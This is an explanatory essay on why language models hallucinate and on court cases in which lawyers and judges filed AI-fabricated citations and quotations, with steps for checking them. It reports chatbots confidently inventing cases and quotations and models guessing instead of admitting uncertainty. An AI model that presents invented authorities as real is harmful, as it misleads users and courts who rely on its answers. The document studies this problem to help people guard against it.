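Next-word prediction is a poor explanation of why the answer was false. "I don't know" is also a sequence of words, and a model can learn to produce it. Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.1 both write their answers in tokens, yet they differ greatly in how often they guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce one word at a time. Their proof covers any program fitted to the patterns of language, whether or not it predicts the next word.

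The slogan also leaves out retrieval. A model that has retrieved the real *Ireland* decision still predicts words, but with the judge's text in its context it is much more likely to report the decision correctly. Kalai and colleagues note that retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing. ColdFusion's 2022 account improved on the slogan by describing how human rankings shaped ChatGPT's answers after the basic training.

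### The word "hallucination" and the prospects for a cure

Many people dislike the word "hallucination". Kalai and colleagues use it but note that the error differs fundamentally from a human's false perception. In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued for "bullshit" instead, in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for the truth. Their strongest point is that "hallucination" suggests a temporary malfunction, although the same process produces both true and false answers. But "bullshit" fits less well when a model abstains because it is unsure. "Hallucination" is now the standard term, and defining it precisely matters more than finding a better name. Kalai and colleagues use it to mean a plausible falsehood, while Fan and colleagues use it to mean an unsupported claim, which would include a true statement of law attributed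 to a real case that doesn't support it.

Differing definitions also explain much of the disagreement over whether hallucination can be eliminated. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can answer every possible input correctly. Kalai and colleagues reply that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. A program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be of little use to most people. The proof rules out a model that is always right, but a model could avoid stating falsehoods without always giving the right answer.

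A simpler safeguard for lawyers is software that compares every citation in a draft with a database of court decisions and blocks any that do not match. This would catch an invented case like Varghese, but not a real decision that fails to support the argument.

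## Court cases since Mata and what they say about checking AI output

The Mata sanctions were national news in June 2023. That November the State Bar of California told lawyers to check AI output for false results, and the American Bar Association issued a formal warning in July 2024. Yet according to Fortune (2026), court decisions about AI hallucinations rose from two or three a month in early 2025 to around five a day by May 2026. This increase suggests that a lack of warnings was not the only reason lawyers filed invented citations.

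### Invented quotations in California

Sylvia Noland, a leasing agent, lost an employment lawsuit in California and appealed. Her lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the briefs himself, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and used other chatbots to check the results for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. In *Noland v. Land* (2025), the California Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated.

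These fabrications were harder to spot than Varghese because most of the decisions Mostafavi cited exist. For example, his brief attributed a quotation about repeated requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) to Schimmel v. Levin, a real California decision that never mentions summary judgment. The opposing lawyers answered the brief without reporting any problem to the court. The judges found the fabrications themselves, and they declined to make Mostafavi pay his opponents' legal fees partly because the opponents had missed the fabrications.

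Mostafavi said he had not known that AI invents legal sources. The judges took him at his word but did not accept ignorance as an excuse, since courts and the press had been discussing the problem for years. They fined him $10,000, ordered him to give his client a copy of the ruling and had another sent to the State Bar.

The appeal would have failed anyway. Noland argued that the trial judge had no power to consider a second request for summary judgment, which conflicts with a 2005 California Supreme Court decision, Le Francois v. Goel. Mata's argument about the time limit was also weak, perhaps not by coincidence. The Court of Appeal quoted another court's observation that AI is more likely to hallucinate when little or no real authority supports the user's position, which would put lawyers with the weakest arguments at the greatest risk.

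In *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, James Mixon, the court's managing attorney, concluded that "AI cannot verify AI." That is a fair claim about chatbots, but not about software that looks up citations in a database.

### More fake cases after a warning

In a New York foreclosure case, Joshua Douglass represented Jean LeTennier, a property owner who had been fighting Deutsche Bank for years. Douglass's opening brief cited six cases that do not exist. The bank's lawyers, from a firm that had published an account of Mata, spotted them and asked for sanctions. Douglass called them citation or formatting errors and said he would correct them. He then cited more fake cases in a paper opposing sanctions, and others in two later letters.

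In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v LeTennier* (2026), the New York Appellate Division counted at least 23 fake cases across five filings, more than half of them submitted after the bank's warning. LeTennier's lawyer, Douglass, reluctantly admitted at the hearing that he had used AI, but the judges did not name the tool. They fined him $5,000 for the fake cases and $2,500 for pursuing a baseless appeal, and ordered LeTennier to pay another $2,500.

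Douglass estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate. The judges called that "simply unacceptable" even if true. At that rate, a brief with 20 citations would contain two inaccurate ones on average. If the errors were independent, only about one such brief in eight would have none.

Ignorance cannot explain what Douglass did after the bank's motion. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned another lawyer who continued after a warning. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports that the lawyer promised it would not happen again and then cited nonexistent cases "at the end of the very next sentence".

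### When somebody else could have checked

The largest penalty came in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. The plaintiffs' side filed three briefs over five months that contained 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations, according to *Parade of Horribles* (2026), an article in the Washington State Bar's NWSidebar. Judge Mark Clarke called the case "a notorious outlier in both degree and volume", according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*.

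Clarke dismissed the case and imposed a $15,500 fine on the out-of-state lawyer who had filed the briefs. In March 2026 he ordered a local lawyer on the same side to pay 15% of a further $94,704 in costs and fees, according to Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026). The total of about $110,000 may not be final, because the case was still active in October, according to *Oregon AI Sanction*, a summary by the software vendor Vaquill AI.

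The local lawyer's excuse resembled LoDuca's in Mata. He argued he had taken no part in the briefing and had not known the court's rules required him to review his colleague's filings, according to Oregon Catalyst's *More AI Hallucinations in an Oregon Court*. The clients also lost their claims. The California judges had been gentler with Noland, deciding her appeal on its merits because nothing suggested she knew about the fabrications.

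Judges have made similar mistakes. In 2025 federal judges Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew rulings after litigants pointed out errors, according to the ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Wingate's law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to summarise information from the court file, and Neals's intern had used ChatGPT. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists misquoted state law, references to people who did not appear in the case and fake quotations from defendants.

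Wingate explained that an early draft had gone onto the public record before the usual review. Rule 11 does not apply to judges, so the two judges faced embarrassment and a senator's questions instead of sanctions.

### What the count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025. It contained 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). The database therefore misses fabrications that nobody noticed or that a lawyer withdrew before a judge commented on them.

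The count doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepare with AI. If AI use doubled while the share of AI-assisted filings with fake citations fell by half, the count would stay the same.

Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*. But one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. Complaints, which open a lawsuit, also tend to cite fewer cases than briefs do.

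The quarterly counts for 2026 have fallen from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models, which fits their improved test results. But the latest figure is probably too low. Earlier in the year he told Scientific American that he was seeing about 350 to 400 decisions a quarter, and his count for the first quarter is now 462. Counts for recent quarters may also grow as he finds more cases.

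Charlotin also told Robert that he doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered". He is surely right when they are compared with the millions of documents people file in court, but that doesn't make it safe to file any particular AI-assisted brief unchecked.

### Who files invented cases

Most people in the database have no lawyer. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Riana Pfefferkorn used Charlotin's data up to October 2025 and found 160 US cases involving people who represented themselves and 114 involving lawyers. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the worldwide total now includes more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers.

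Pfefferkorn also found that half of the lawyers' firms were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Small firms make up much of the American legal profession, and she had no count of how often firms of each size use AI, so these figures don't prove that small firms are more careless. Of the 34 cases where the AI tool was identified, 18 involved ChatGPT, six involved Westlaw's AI tools and three involved LexisNexis's. ChatGPT's share may partly reflect how widely it is used.

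### Why it keeps happening

Many lawyers say, like Mostafavi, that they did not know AI could invent a case. Some are surely telling the truth, but saying so may also help a lawyer who faces a fine. Experiments suggest that knowing about the problem helps only somewhat. In a Boston University study described by Scientific American, researchers warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex maths. The warning made students more likely to check the summaries but had no significant effect on the maths, where some already trusted ChatGPT. General advice to be skeptical of AI answers, like ColdFusion's, may work just as unevenly.

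Some of the students also blamed the time limit, and lawyers give the same reason. In May 2026, Jason Greaves told a federal judge that "tight time constraints" had led him to use Claude to draft a motion that contained "phantom" quotations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). A deadline can explain why a lawyer skips a check once, but it is a poor explanation for three briefs over five months in Oregon, or for Douglass's failure to correct errors that his opponents had already found.

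People may also stop checking because the answers are usually right. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, told Scientific American that users who never check have no reason to question the tool. Even those who do check may find no errors when errors are rare. If 2% of citations are false, someone who checks 20 of them has a two-in-three chance of finding nothing wrong.

Experiments support part of this explanation. Nightingale and colleagues asked people to classify images and gave them advice that was right only half the time. Among those who believed the advice came from AI, people with a favourable view of AI did worse than the others. In a Wharton study, feedback on each answer and cash rewards reduced people's deference to faulty AI but did not eliminate it. Neither experiment followed lawyers through months of mostly correct answers, so the effect of an AI's good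 track record on them is still a plausible guess.

Lack of money probably explains many of the self-represented cases. Pfefferkorn argues that most Americans cannot afford a lawyer and so depend on free or cheap AI tools. Her evidence is indirect, because she counted who had a lawyer, not who could afford one. Lack of money is a weaker explanation for failing to check the chatbot's citations, since anyone can look them up for free on CourtListener, a website run by the non-profit Free Law Project. But people without legal training may not know the site exists, or be able to tell whether a real decision helps their case.

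Misplaced confidence fits the widest range of cases, including those of lawyers who had time to check and had already been warned. Lawyers can misplace their confidence in a colleague as well as in a machine, as LoDuca and the local lawyer in Oregon did. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a similar finding outside the law, that service workers failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

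### What a proper check involves

The first step is to look up the citation in a legal database and check that the name, court and year all match. One of the fake cases in LeTennier, "Tishman Realty & Construction Co. v Regan", had a citation that leads to an Illinois case with a different name. Searching for the name alone is also risky, because judges repeat the names of fake cases when they sanction the lawyers who cited them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a notice that LexisNexis was introducing to warn readers that such rulings contain "unverifiable citations that may be invalid".

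The lawyer then has to read the decision and confirm that it contains any words quoted from it and supports the point it is cited for. Finally, the lawyer consults a citator, a service that tracks whether later courts have overturned or weakened a decision. Commercial citators require a subscription, though Hicks writes that Free Law Project is building a free one.

| Case | Error | Step that would have caught it |
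|---|---|---|
| Mata | Varghese, an invented decision | Look up the citation |
| Noland | Invented quotations from real decisions | Read the decisions |
| LeTennier | Tishman, an invented decision | Look up the citation |
| LeTennier | Wells Fargo v. Erobobo, a real decision that held the opposite | Read the decision |
| Couvrette | 15 invented decisions | Look up the citations |
| Wingate's and Neals's rulings | Misquoted law, wrong people and fake quotations from defendants | Compare the draft with the law and the case file |

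A lookup takes minutes, but most of Mostafavi's citations would have passed it. A citator would not have caught any of the errors in the table, but it is still necessary because, in tests that Hicks cites, even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

Lawyers also need to search for decisions that go against their arguments. Mostafavi could have checked every case in his brief without finding *Le Francois*, just as Schwartz could have looked up all of ChatGPT's suggestions without finding *Ireland*.

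### When AI is still worth using

The judges in Mata, Noland and LeTennier all accepted that lawyers may use AI. The New York judges wrote that it could save clients money and improve access to justice, particularly in rural areas.

How much time AI saves depends largely on how much less work it takes to check an answer than to produce one. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to find a decision on an obscure point, but only 20 minutes to look up and read one that a chatbot suggests. Even if only one suggestion in three is real and useful, the lawyer spends an hour checking instead of three hours searching. AI saves much less time when it summarizes a thousand pages of evidence, because the only full check is to read the pages. Axios notes that double-checking can use up the hours that AI saves.

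Refusing to use AI at all also has drawbacks, especially for people who cannot afford a lawyer and may have no better source of help. Mohamed and Curran (2026), in *When AI-Generated Letters, Complaints, and Claims Become Litigation Pressure*, write from the point of view of businesses that have to defend themselves against such people. They accept that AI can help those with legitimate claims organise facts and understand legal processes, but warn that it also helps opportunists file more claims and more polished ones.

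AI is also becoming hard to avoid. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) describes a November 2026 Guardian report that an English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case, which apparently came from an AI answer in an internet search. Bans can also fail. Neals's letter in The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) shows that his policy already prohibited generative AI in legal research and drafting when his intern used ChatGPT. Comparing the draft with the case file would have exposed the fake quotations even if no one knew the intern had broken the rule.
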